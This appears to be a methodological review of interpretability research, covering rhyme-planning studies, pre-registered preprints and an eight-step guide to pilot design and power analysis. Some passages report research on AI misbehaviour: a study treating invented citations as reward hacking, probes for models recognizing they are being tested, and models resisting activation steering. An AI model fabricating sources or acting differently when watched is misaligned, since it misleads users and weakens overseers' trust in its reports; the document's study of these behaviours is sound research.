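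This is good evidence that the earlier words are related to the rhyme, but planning may not be the only reason. The two lines of a couplet usually share a topic, so a line that follows one about moonlight may well end in "night" because of its subject. Steering only partly controls for this, because first lines ending in "-ight" may tend to share certain subjects, and the average could capture those subjects as well as the sound.

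### Where the follow-up studies conflict

| Study | Open models tested | Does changing the line break redirect the rhyme? | Do earlier words lead up to the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Not tested separately from the end of the first line | Seldom |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | Strongly only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Yes, in all |
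| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | No | Not tested |

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. In every model that Maar and colleagues tested, steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme, and they count this as forward planning. Ma and Rui patched that word and got much the same result in most of their models, but took it to mean that the model keeps reading the rhyme from the word itself. Ma and Rui's interpretation seems safer. A model that improvises also has to use the word it is rhyming with, so changing that word's representation would change the rhyme as well.

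The conflict over backward planning is more substantial because both Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models. Their tests may differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it completed the line, and the steering alone may have produced the new rhyme, whatever words came before it. In Maar and colleagues' test, a line could pass even if only its last two or three words led up to the rhyme. Both results would then fit a model that prepares a short phrase but not a whole line.

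The studies agree more about the line break. Maar and colleagues also found that Gemma 3 27B uses it, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. The effect also appears in Gemma 2 9B, so it is less likely to be an accident of one training run. But Gemma 3 27B still rhymed well when they blocked attention to either the line break or the last word, and its rhyming broke down only when they blocked both. The line break is therefore sufficient to redirect the rhyme in this model, but not necessary for it.

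These results also make it unlikely that size alone sets the boundary Jacopin describes. Gemma 2 9B uses the line break, while the larger Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B apparently don't. One of the two Gemma models would therefore be a better choice for the next pilot than the largest model available. A researcher could patch the line break, remove the last word from the resulting lines, and apply the completion test from Maar and colleagues, using couplets on matched topics. That would show whether the rhyme stored at the line break shapes the rest of the line, as it seems to in Claude.

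## Three studies with rules fixed in advance

Researchers often make choices about an experiment after seeing some of its data. Ma and Rui, for example, used the same five pairs of prompts to choose how many attention heads to replace and to measure the effect. In three preprints from November 2026, researchers limited such choices by fixing rules before taking the measurements the rules applied to. All three studies are small, and other researchers have had little time to check them.

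### Freezing a plan

Pre-registration means writing down the hypotheses, the analysis and the criteria for success before collecting the data, and storing the document where any later change would be noticed. Researchers therefore have to state what would count as failure. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that many mechanistic interpretations don't state this.

A public registry keeps an independent record of when researchers filed their plan. Some interpretability researchers instead keep the plan in their own files and publish a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, so a reader can check that a copy of the plan matches the frozen version. The hash doesn't show when the researchers froze the plan. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) acknowledges that the only record of when its plan was frozen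 is in a private repository.

Researchers can still run a pilot before freezing a prediction. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, made some of its numerical predictions after two pilot runs and froze them before a sweep of 1,296 runs. Of the study's fourteen original predictions, seven held, four failed and three had split results.

Fixing the plan in advance also makes a surprising result easier to believe. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) reports the opposite of what it predicted about the geometry of sparse autoencoder features. Without a fixed plan, readers might suspect that someone had adjusted the analysis until it produced a striking result.

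### Names that small models fail to produce

*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tests whether a small language model that reads a description of an object forms an internal state that predicts the object's name, and whether that state differs when the model fails to produce the name. The experiments tested Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini on 200 concrete nouns. Cárdenas Piepereit made the methodological decisions, and AI agents wrote the descriptions and code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper.

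His rule required two kinds of evidence, at nearby layers, for the claim that the state predicts the name. Patching the state into a prompt without a description had to make the name more likely than several control patches did. At least one of two methods for reading the name from the state also had to work. All nine combinations of model and type of description passed.

The rule was easier to pass than it sounds. One of the reading methods stayed near chance almost throughout, but the rule required only the other to succeed. In the middle layers, the patch copied the states of every token in the description, which is close to giving the model the description itself. Halfway through the network, this patch raised the log-probability of the name by 6.8 to 16.6 more than an unrelated description did. Copying only the last token's state raised it by at most 0.15, which would multiply the name's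 probability by about 1.16. Cárdenas Piepereit reports both results and considers the single-token evidence weak.

To study naming failures, he sorted the objects by what each model could do:

| Model | Named the object | Failed to name it, but chose the right description | Failed at both | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 30 | 65 | 27 | 78 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 148 | 33 | 5 | 14 |
| Phi-3-mini | 138 | 39 | 6 | 17 |

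He had planned to compare objects that a model recognized but couldn't name with objects it could neither recognize nor name. Two models had only five or six objects in the second group, which triggered a stopping rule, so he compared the recognized but unnamed objects with named ones instead.

He made this change after seeing the group sizes but before measuring the activations he wanted to compare. He could tell from the group sizes how often the models succeeded, but not which comparison of their internal states would support his hypothesis.

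Models tend to name familiar objects, so a difference between the groups in the new comparison could reflect familiarity. To control for this, he matched unnamed objects to named ones on familiarity, word frequency and three other properties, which left 15 pairs for Qwen2-0.5B, 30 for SmolLM2 and 34 for Phi-3-mini. He excluded the 15 Qwen pairs from the overall verdict.

For each object, he then measured how closely the state from its description matched the state from a paraphrase of that description, compared with the states from paraphrases of the other objects' descriptions. This measures how consistently a model represents an object, but not whether the state contains the object's name.

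### What changing the test costs

The project plan called for an equivalence test, which can show that two groups differ by less than a chosen margin in either direction. Before measuring, Cárdenas Piepereit replaced it with a non-inferiority test and a separate deficit test. Let d be the consistency of the unnamed objects minus that of the named ones, in standard deviations. With a margin of 0.30, the tests work as follows:

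| Test | What the data must rule out | What researchers can then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | d ≤ −0.30 and d ≥ 0.30 | The groups are about equal |
| Non-inferiority | d ≤ −0.30 | The unnamed objects are at most slightly worse |
| Deficit | d ≥ 0 | The unnamed objects are worse |

A model counted as evidence for the hypothesis if it passed the non-inferiority test and showed no significant deficit, and as evidence against it if it failed that test and showed a significant deficit. If neither test was significant, the result was inconclusive, and if both were, the model had a deficit too small to matter.

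The new tests suit the hypothesis, which was only that the unnamed objects' states would be no less consistent. But they make support easier to obtain, because the data have to rule out a difference beyond the margin in only one direction. They also can't show that the groups are alike.

Phi-3-mini's adjusted difference was +0.27, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.75. It passed the non-inferiority test and so supported the hypothesis. It would have failed an equivalence test with the same margin, because the interval extends far above 0.30.

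SmolLM2 had an adjusted difference of −0.63 and a significant deficit, so it counted against the hypothesis. The overall verdict was mixed. Cárdenas Piepereit still declines to call the SmolLM2 result a falsification. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated with a different method from the test's, runs from −1.40 to 0.14, and part of the difference was present in the token vectors before the first layer.

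These doubts are reasonable with 30 pairs, but he added both analyses after seeing the result. Fixing a rule in advance is partly meant to prevent researchers from explaining away unwelcome results. He still reports the registered verdict in the paper.

The plan also included a more direct check of whether unnamed objects had less name information. He left it out of the first draft and added it after an internal review. Patching the description's states helped less for unnamed objects than for named ones in all three models, but the similarity between the description's state and the name's state did not differ significantly between the two groups. He concludes that unnamed objects had less name information but still had some.

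Cárdenas Piepereit froze the plan as a hashed file on 12 November 2026, five days before the date on the paper, and did not enter it in a public registry. The frozen files included the group sizes, so he knew them by then. He attributes the stopping rule to an earlier project plan in one place and to the pre-registration in another. If the rule was only in the earlier plan, the hash can't show that he wrote it before he knew the group sizes.

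### Telling invented citations from real ones

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tests whether language models invent citations because their training rewards answers that look well sourced. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for the real goal, such as looking well sourced, while doing worse on the goal itself. Naboulsi registered the plan for all four experiments in a public registry, the Open Science Framework, on 27 May 2026, before any model generated the answers the paper analyzes.

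The mechanistic experiment tested whether a linear probe could detect invented citations from a model's activations. The hypothesis was about Tülu-3-70B-Instruct, an open 70-billion-parameter model, and the registration also listed the 8-billion-parameter version as a check on scale. Naboulsi could run only the smaller model, because there was no budget left and the available graphics card had 12 GB of memory. Even that model fitted only with its weights rounded to 4 bits, so the activations came from a slightly different network from the one that had written the citations.

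The registration set a threshold of 0.70 for the probe's AUROC. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen invented citation a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. An AUROC just above 0.5 would mean little, even though 0.52 would be statistically significant with about 2,300 test citations if the citations were independent.

The main probe learned to separate true general statements from false ones using 4,026 examples. It scored 0.947 on other general statements but 0.434 on 4,587 citations from the model's answers. Twenty probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.398 and 0.625, so 0.434 is no different from chance. No layer gave a score above 0.528 on the citations.

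The plan specified that a null result, which the truth probe gave when it failed to transfer to citations, would not show that the model lacked a signal for invented citations. This is correct, because the model could represent the difference between true and false statements in one direction and the difference between real and invented citations in another.

Naboulsi then trained a probe on half the citations and tested it on citations from other questions, where it scored 0.886. Under the plan, this citation probe would become the main result if it beat the truth probe by more than 0.10. It did, so the 8-billion-parameter model met the threshold. The rule was registered in advance, but it gave the hypothesis a second, easier way to pass.

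*Polymorphism Is Rotation* sets no thresholds for probe accuracy, because the score depends partly on what the probe itself can learn. The shuffled-label controls were run on the truth probe. Running the same control on the citation probe would show how high that probe could score by chance.

### Difficulty and the untested larger model

The citation probe might have been detecting difficult questions instead of invented citations, since a model could be more likely to invent sources when a question is difficult. The plan therefore required it to outperform a probe for difficulty. Naboulsi estimated each question's difficulty from how often a related base model, Llama-3.1-8B, included any citation across four answers. A probe trained to predict this estimate from the same activations scored 0.522 at separating invented from real citations. On obscure and unanswerable questions, the citation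 probe scored 0.895 and the difficulty probe 0.530.

This control is weaker than the gap suggests. Difficulty is measured from four answers, so it has only five possible levels, and many questions must share the lowest ones because the base model gave a citation in only 21% of its answers. How often a base model cites anything may also depend more on its writing habits than on the question. Naboulsi wrote the control's code the day after the citation probe scored 0.886, and reports this because the order could matter.

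The probe could also have relied on the subject of a citation. An AI judge labelled most of the citations in the wider study, and it accepted 57% of legal ones as real but only 34% of academic and 27% of medical ones. So a probe that only detected court cases would beat chance, though it probably wouldn't reach 0.886. Comparing invented and real citations within the same answer would control for both subject and difficulty.

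None of this tests the registered hypothesis, which concerned the 70-billion-parameter model, and Naboulsi correctly describes it as untested. The larger model might represent invented citations differently, just as the importance of function-vector heads changed with model size in Yin and Steinhardt's experiments.

### Stopping on power instead of significance

Another of Naboulsi's experiments shows that researchers can depart from a public plan without noticing. It tested whether training after the base stage increases invented citations most for obscure but real works. The registration listed 23 model versions, but Naboulsi ran 12 and did not record the change. It was discovered only after the main test had found no significant effect. Using 12 versions lowered the test's statistical power from the planned 97.5% to 73%.

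Naboulsi then committed to adding three specific versions from the registered list and to stopping once the power exceeded 80%, regardless of the test result. This is a sound stopping rule because power depends on the design and on an effect size chosen beforehand. Stopping when the result became significant would have made a false positive more likely, because the test has another chance to reach significance by chance each time researchers add data. With 15 versions, the power was 83%, and the test again found no significant effect.

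Although the rule was set in advance, the recount came after the first null result. If the first test had been significant, perhaps nobody would have compared the list of models with the registration. Naboulsi reports the results for both 12 and 15 versions, which at least lets readers see what the extra data changed.

### Choosing a layer on one set of questions

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied when models ask an expert for help. A model earned 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and lost points if it consulted the expert. At the highest waiting penalty, even a correct expert answer earned at most −0.5 points, so answering alone was always better. All seven models in the main experiment still asked for help, on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

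In the mechanistic part, the researchers looked for internal states that affect this decision in Qwen3-4B, Gemma-4-E4B-it and SmolLM3-3B. They gave each model the same question under two conditions, such as with and without a waiting cost, and patched the state from one condition into the other. They then measured the change in the decision margin, which is the log-probability of asking for help minus that of the most likely answer.

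They scanned eight layers on 128 questions from MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test. In each model, they chose one layer at the number giving the cost and one at the last token of the prompt. They then tested these choices on 512 science questions from ARC-Challenge.

Using the same questions for both steps would have risked the same selection error as the search through 100 attention heads, where the highest score was due to chance. Suppose patching has no effect at any of the eight layers, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one layer looks significant is:

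1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%

Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models resist changes to their activations, shows how the error can arise. The study tested two layers of Gemma-2-27B and selected the one where resistance was more common. It chose a layer in a Llama model on similar grounds, and acknowledges that choosing by favourable outcomes could introduce bias. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) avoids this by using some concepts to choose the layer and intervention strength, then scoring the others.

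You and colleagues also added random perturbations of the same size as a control:

adjusted effect = change after patching − change after random perturbation

The subtraction removes any effect that comes merely from disturbing the layer.

The study made 36 comparisons across three models, two patching positions (the cost number and the last token), three changes to the prompt and two versions of the task. A comparison passed only if patching in both directions shifted the margin as predicted, after correction for 72 tests. Eighteen passed, far more than chance would produce. In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, patching at either position reproduced the effect of introducing a cost. Patching at the last token reproduced the effect of describing the cost as a wait in all three models, but patching at the cost number did not.

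The results at the cost number are more informative about how the models use the cost, because later layers have to carry the information from there to the answer. A change at the last token can act almost directly on the logits, as in Jacopin's rhyme experiments. You et al. reduced this problem by excluding the final tenth of the layers at the last token. A change in the margin also does not necessarily change the decision.

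The 18 failures are harder to interpret. The chosen layer may have done well on the first set of questions by chance, or the model may use another layer for science questions. Testing a second set of MMLU-Redux questions as well would have helped distinguish these explanations.

### Which problems the rules could solve

| Study | Protected against | Could not protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Choosing the comparison after seeing the internal states | Too few pairs, and a patch that nearly copied the description |
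| Naboulsi | Lowering the threshold, or treating failed transfer as proof that no signal exists | Missing compute, and a crude measure of difficulty |
| You and colleagues | Reporting the effect of a lucky layer | Uncertainty about why half of the comparisons failed |

Only Naboulsi's plan was dated independently. You et al. do not describe their study as pre-registered, so readers have to trust that the team chose the layers before the test. Separate test questions still offer some protection, because an outsider can repeat the test at the same layers with new questions.

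A rule fixed in time can also be useless if no possible result would count as a failure. Naboulsi drafted such a rule for comparing prompts that request citations with prompts that request long answers. Under the first draft, the thesis would have stood whether the difference was positive, negative or close to zero. Reviewers caught this, and under the final version a clearly negative difference counted against the claim that requests for citations were responsible. Checking a rule for this problem takes a few minutes and needs no data.

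The experiment can also fail in a way that gives no evidence about the hypothesis. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, therefore labels each prediction passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable if the measurement or intervention fails its own validity check, and that label is never changed to passed or failed later.

In the same study, the researchers have trained three networks with new seeds but not examined them, so that they can test later predictions on them. These networks serve as separate test data, whereas the help-seeking study used 512 new questions and tested them on the same three trained models.

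## Designing a pilot for a larger experiment

Fixing rules in advance protects a study only if the rules are good. The procedure below has eight steps, and an invented example illustrates each one.

Suppose a model completes "Machu Picchu is in a country whose capital is" with "Lima". A person would probably think of Peru first, though the prompt doesn't mention it. The model might also identify Peru first, or it might have learned a direct association between Machu Picchu and Lima from its training text. A researcher wants to know whether the model identifies Peru before it answers.

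### Step 1: State the claim and what would end the project

The researcher needs a testable definition of "retrieves." She takes it to mean that the model's state at the last token of the landmark's name contains the country, and that later layers use this information to answer.

To test the claim, she replaces Peru with Egypt inside the model. She averages the states at the last token of ten Egyptian landmark names, subtracts the average for ten Peruvian ones, and adds the difference to the state for Machu Picchu. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one landmark. If the model uses the country, it should now assign a higher probability to "Cairo" than to "Lima".

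A swap that changed only capitals wouldn't be convincing, because the Egyptian average could encode a direct association with Cairo. Her prompts therefore also ask about currencies and official languages. The model processes the landmark before the question, so the same swap has to change all three answers.

She scores each prompt on the patching scale, where 1 now means the model responds as it would to an Egyptian landmark, and then subtracts the score of a control swap of the same size.

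The claim also needs a population. Hers is one model, a list of landmarks whose countries the model knows, and this kind of swap. The definition should include the intervention because changing it can change the result. Asiaee compressed a network that classifies handwritten digits, then swapped matching internal values in the compressed and original versions to see whether they still gave the same answer. One compressed network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%.

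The project ends if the swap works on a known case but has a negligible effect on the two-step questions. This result would refute only the claim as she defined it, because the model could still retrieve Peru at a later token.

### Step 2: Order the checks by chance of failure per cost

In the essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Jacob Steinhardt says he used to do the easy parts of a project first, and often had to throw them away when a hard part proved impossible. He recommends starting with whatever gives the most information per unit of time.

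The researcher has two checks to make. Check A is whether the model can answer the two-step questions and both halves of each one ("Machu Picchu is in the country of" and "The capital of Peru is"). It costs 1 day and fails half the time. Check B is whether she can build a working country swap. It costs 5 days and fails 20% of the time. If either failure ends the project, the average costs are:

A first: 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 days

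B first: 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 5.8 days

Comparing the two sums for any pair of checks gives a simple rule. A should go first if

chance that A fails / cost of A > chance that B fails / cost of B

Here the ratios are 0.5 and 0.04 per day. Her estimates are guesses, but A would still come first unless its chance of failure were below 4%.

If checks are independent and each can fail only at its end, sorting them by the ratio gives the order with the least expected effort for any number of checks, because swapping two neighbouring checks doesn't affect the expected effort spent on the others. Steinhardt is therefore too pessimistic about this case when he writes that comparing orders soon becomes impractical, since ten checks can go in more than 3.6 million orders.

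The order of tasks can change if a failure may show up partway through a task. Steinhardt's formula for that case is −ln(chance of success) / time. In his example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. The easy task should go first if failures appear only at the end, but the hard one should go first if they can appear at any moment, though the margin is small.

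He also suggests looking for a quick way to test whether a task is feasible before doing it properly, such as building a "cheating" version that shows the best result one could hope for. The researcher can do this in an afternoon by replacing the whole state at the end of "Machu Picchu" with the state from an Egyptian landmark. If even this doesn't change the answer, the more selective country swap probably won't either, and she can save most of the five days.

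### Step 3: Validate the instrument on a known mechanism

The simplest positive control is the one-step prompt "Machu Picchu is in the country of". The answer is the country itself, so the swap should change it from "Peru" to "Egypt". Because this effect will probably be large, she also weakens the swap until it moves the score by only about 0.1, the smallest effect she will care about, and checks that her analysis still detects it.

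Passing this test shows that the swap can change the country, but not that it can reveal a middle fact. To test that, she needs a model that she already knows reaches its answer in a particular way. For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pick out the indirect object with a known circuit, so they could score a method by how well it ranked the circuit's true edges above the others.

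The researcher could train two small models on made-up landmarks:

- The first learns which country each landmark is in, and each country's capital, currency and language, but never sees a two-step question in training. If it can answer such questions anyway, it must be combining facts, and the swap should change all three answers.
- The second learns a capital, a currency and a language for each landmark, which she assigns at random so that no country connects them. A swap built from landmarks with the same capital should change the capital and leave the other two answers alone.

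If the swap doesn't distinguish these models, she can't use it to answer her question about the real one. Passing this test is weaker evidence that the swap will work on the real model, because trained-in mechanisms may be easier to find.

Mueller and colleagues also point out that the replacement input largely defines the task. In the indirect object task, replacing one of the names with a random name tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random one, which is easier than choosing between the two people in the sentence. So the researcher decides which landmark will replace which before she compares methods or models.

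Some methods give good scores even when there is nothing to find. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined probes for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers build these probes by subtracting the average activations for ordinary prompts from the average for prompts that announce a test. When Noël shuffled the labels, the resulting direction had nothing to do with testing but still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. One reason is that the score comes from the best layer, and with many layers to choose from, a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

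The researcher can make her control swaps in a similar way, by shuffling which landmarks count as Egyptian and which as Peruvian. The controls have to go through every step of the analysis, including any choice of layer.

### Step 4: Choose the models

A pilot on one model helps with an experiment on another only if something carries over between them. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which mechanisms in two models could correspond:

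| Axis | What both models would have in the example |
|---|---|
| Function | Heads that carry the country to the end of the prompt |
| Position | These heads in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Development | These heads appearing after a similar amount of training |
| Relation | These heads taking their input from the same kind of component |
| Configuration | A similar geometric arrangement of countries in the activations, or of the heads in the weights |

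Trott considers function the only criterion on which two circuits must match to count as the same, but thinks matches on the others can strengthen the case.

He tried out two of the axes, position and development, on heads that attend to the preceding token. An induction head usually depends on such a head. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine seeds at each size, and measured the heads' attention on ten short stories at 16 points in training.

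The heads appeared at about the same point in training at all four sizes, with attention to the preceding token rising sharply at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. It rose slightly earlier and more steeply in the larger models, and reached a higher peak. The curves for two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for different sizes 0.95. The similar timing of the rise is better evidence of consistency than these correlations, because any two curves that start low, rise and level off will correlate strongly.

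The heads were much less consistent in where they formed. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to appear in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. A hypothesis about a larger model may therefore be able to predict when a head will form, as well as what it will do. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so his results don't show that they do the same job in each model. He also chose a very simple behaviour, and all the models had the same training data.

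Researchers disagree about whether a pilot should start with a small model or with the model they ultimately want to explain. Small models take less compute, and some are available in several versions trained with different random seeds. A small model may also have a weak form of the mechanism. Maar and colleagues report signs of rhyme planning even in the smallest models they tested, though weaker than in the larger ones.

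The main argument for starting with the target model is that the small one may lack the mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen3 models rhymed more than half of their couplets, while the smaller ones failed more often. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, GPT-2 small gave the right name in 92% of indirect object prompts, but correctly answered only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour and none of the addition problems. They add that GPT-2 small may use qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models.

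Size alone doesn't show whether a model can do a task. In the same benchmark, Llama-3.1 8B got only 71% of the indirect object prompts right, while Qwen-2.5 0.5B got 99%. Accuracy also depends on the scoring method. The benchmark scored the text each model generated, so a model could lose marks by continuing the sentence in some other way. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3% for GPT-2 small, but they required only that the model give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

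Starting small may also be unnecessary if automated tools can repeat an analysis on any model, because researchers would then have little need to generalize from one model to another. Trott replies that they would still need a theory to explain the similarities and differences they found. This is a fair reason to study generalization, but it doesn't justify running a pilot on a small model when the target model costs only a little more.

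In the example, the researcher can debug her code and test the swap on a small model. She should still run the pilot on the target model, because she needs to know how much the effect varies between prompts in that model, and the variation may be very different in a small one.

### Step 5: Find the unit of independence

The researcher writes 80 prompts by putting landmarks into sentence templates. Prompts from the same template tend to give similar results, so they provide less information than 80 unrelated prompts. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number:

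n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of prompts and m is the number per template. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance that comes from differences between templates. If ρ is 0, every prompt counts in full. If it is 1, all prompts from a template give the same result, so only the number of templates matters. With ρ = 0.2:

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Effective number |
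|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 33 |
| 20 | 4 | 80 | 50 |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 800 | 8,000 | 50 |

With ten templates, the effective number can never exceed 10/0.2, or 50, however many landmarks she uses. If she writes ten more, she can reach 50 with only 80 prompts, so she chooses 20 templates with four prompts each.

Templates are only one source of similarity. Prompts about Peruvian landmarks all involve the same middle fact, so she also has to include many countries. She should calculate the effective number for each kind of grouping and be wary of any grouping where it is much smaller than it is for templates.

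The rhyme-planning experiments show how much clustering can matter in practice. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui redirected 63% of rhymes (95% interval 48% to 78%), using 20 samples from each of five prompt pairs. They calculated the interval by resampling whole pairs, so its width shows how many independent samples would have been equally informative:

standard error = 0.15 / 1.96 = 0.077

n_eff = 0.63 × 0.37 / 0.077² ≈ 40

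The 100 samples therefore carry about as much information as 40 independent ones. The clustering formula then gives a ρ of about 0.08. If ρ had been 0.2, the 100 samples would have been equivalent to only 21 independent ones.

Even 40 is probably optimistic. Resampling a handful of groups tends to give intervals that are too narrow. A t-interval, which accounts for having only five pairs, would run from roughly 39% to 87%. More samples from the same pairs would hardly have narrowed this interval.

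Noël's study of test-recognition probes is a more extreme case. He wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and built a probe from each of the 36 combinations, keeping the rest of the text identical. He then measured the correlation between each probe's score and model size across four Qwen2.5 models. The correlation was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15, and ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Two published studies had disagreed about its sign, and both of their results fall within this range.

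Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Noël used a reliability coefficient that runs from 0 to 1, with 0.80 as the usual standard for comparing models. The coefficient was 0.018 with one combination of wordings. Unlimited test items would raise it to only 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. He estimates that about nine wordings would reach 0.80 if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest. These figures are rough because they come from only four models. The general pattern recurred in two other model families, though the size of the effects varied.

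If the researcher later wants to compare two models on the Machu Picchu task, she should therefore use the same set of templates for both and report the result for each template. For a claim about models in general, each model counts as one independent observation.

### Step 6: Plan from the variance and the smallest effect that matters

Suppose the pilot gives an average effect of 0.22, and the averages for the 20 templates have a standard deviation of 0.25. The researcher should not plan the main experiment around the 0.22, because a pilot's estimate is imprecise and researchers are more likely to continue when it happens to be high. *A call for greater transparency in piloting* (2025) notes that researchers frequently use pilots this way, and cites published warnings. In one of these, *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, Albers and Lakens (2018) show that even the choice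 of formula for the effect size can change the planned sample size. Liu and Yamamoto (2026) argue in *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?* that a power calculation based on earlier data is itself an estimate, with uncertainty that researchers usually ignore.

She needs a smallest effect of interest instead. *Sample Size Justification* (2023), which describes six ways to defend a sample size, recommends asking which effects would be interesting. She settles on 0.1 because if the country accounts for less than a tenth of the change between the two answers, more than nine tenths is left to explain. Another researcher could argue for 0.2. Either choice is reasonable if she makes it before seeing the results.

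The pilot can tell her how much the effect varies, although this estimate is also uncertain. Whitehead, Julious and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial*, describe a correction that replaces the pilot's variance with the upper end of its likely range:

inflated variance = pilot variance × k / χ²

Here k is the number of independent units minus one, and χ² is the 20th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. A study planned this way should have at least the intended power about 80% of the time. For 20 templates, k is 19 and χ² is 13.7, so she multiplies the variance by 1.39. With ten templates, the factor would be 1.67.

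She also wants to be able to show that the effect is negligible, if it is. Showing that a true effect of zero lies between −0.1 and 0.1 takes slightly more data than detecting an effect of 0.1, because the 7.85 in the earlier formula for sample size becomes 8.57. Her choices make a large difference to the number of templates she needs for 80% power:

| Basis for planning | Templates needed |
|---|---|
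| The pilot's average effect, 0.22 | 11 |
| The smallest effect of interest, 0.1 | 50 |
| The same, with enough data to show a negligible effect | 54 |
| The same, with the inflated variance | 75 |

The main experiment will therefore use 75 new templates with four prompts each, for a total of 300 prompts. If she had based the sample size on the effect measured in the pilot, she would have planned a main experiment smaller than the pilot.

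A larger pilot reduces the inflation factor, so some pilot size minimizes the total sample across both studies. For clinical trials with two groups and 90% power, Whitehead and colleagues recommend a pilot with 75 patients per group if the expected effect is at most 0.1 standard deviations, 25 if it is 0.2, 15 if it is 0.5, and 10 if it is 0.8. These numbers don't apply directly to paired tests on prompts, where saving a few prompts is seldom worth the effort. Minimizing the total sample is more useful when each independent unit is expensive, such as a newly trained model.

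### Step 7: Correct for scanning and repeated looks

If the swap works, the researcher will want to know which attention heads carry information about the country to the end of the prompt. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 candidates. If none of them matters and she tests each at the 5% level, she should expect about 7 false positives (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). Correlation between the heads' results doesn't change this average.

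The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each head then has to reach a significance level of 0.035%, and detecting a given effect with 80% power takes about 2.5 times as many independent prompts as it would without the correction. She can reduce this number by scanning all the heads on one set of templates and testing only the best five on another. She then corrects for five tests instead of 144, which takes about 1.5 times as many prompts in the second set as an uncorrected test would. Asiaee also mentions methods that control the share of false positives among the heads a researcher reports. These miss fewer real effects, so they suit a scan that will lead to further tests.

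An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable if a researcher decides in advance how many prompts to run. If she instead checks the results five times at evenly spaced points and stops as soon as they are significant, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

Asiaee's intervals allow for this because they are anytime-valid, meaning that, with 95% probability, the true average lies inside the interval at every look. The simplest version divides the 5% risk of error among all possible looks, allowing about 3% at the first observation, 0.76% at the second, 0.34% at the third and so on. This makes the interval wider. For a score between 0 and 1, the margin of error after 300 observations is 0.16, compared with 0.08 for an interval of the same type that is valid for only one look.

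A more efficient version uses imagined bets. For each possible value of the average, a gambler starts with $1 and bets against that value after every observation, on terms that would be fair if the value were correct. If it is correct, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The interval therefore excludes every value against which the gambler has reached $20. It excludes wrong values quickly when the scores vary little.

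In Asiaee's test on the indirect object task, a 13-head circuit recovered an average of 97% of GPT-2 small's behaviour. The betting method needed 102 samples to establish that the true figure was at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,875.

The method assumes that observations are independent, so for the country swap the researcher should enter one average per template instead of four separate prompt scores. It also assumes that scores have fixed limits, so Asiaee sets negative patching effects to 0 and those above 1 to 1. This adjustment can create an apparent effect where there is none. If the swap moves half the prompts by +0.2 and the other half by −0.2, the true average is 0, but the adjusted average is 0.1, which equals her smallest effect of interest. Adjusting the control swap in the same way and subtracting it removes this bias if the two swaps' scores vary equally when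 neither has a real effect.

### Step 8: Fix the criteria for going on, revising and stopping

The researcher has to write these criteria before she runs the pilot, although they depend on the margin from step 6. A pilot with 20 templates is too small for her to rely on an equivalence test to decide when to stop. The test would show that the effect is negligible only if the 90% interval lay entirely between −0.1 and 0.1. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the interval extends 0.097 in each direction, so the observed average would have to be almost exactly zero. This would happen about 4% of the time even if the swap had no effect.

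She therefore uses an easier stopping rule for the pilot, one that only requires the upper end of the interval to be below 0.1:

| Pilot result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The model answers fewer than 80% of the two-step questions, or the swap fails a control | Revise |
| The controls work, and the upper end of the 90% interval is below 0.1 | Stop |
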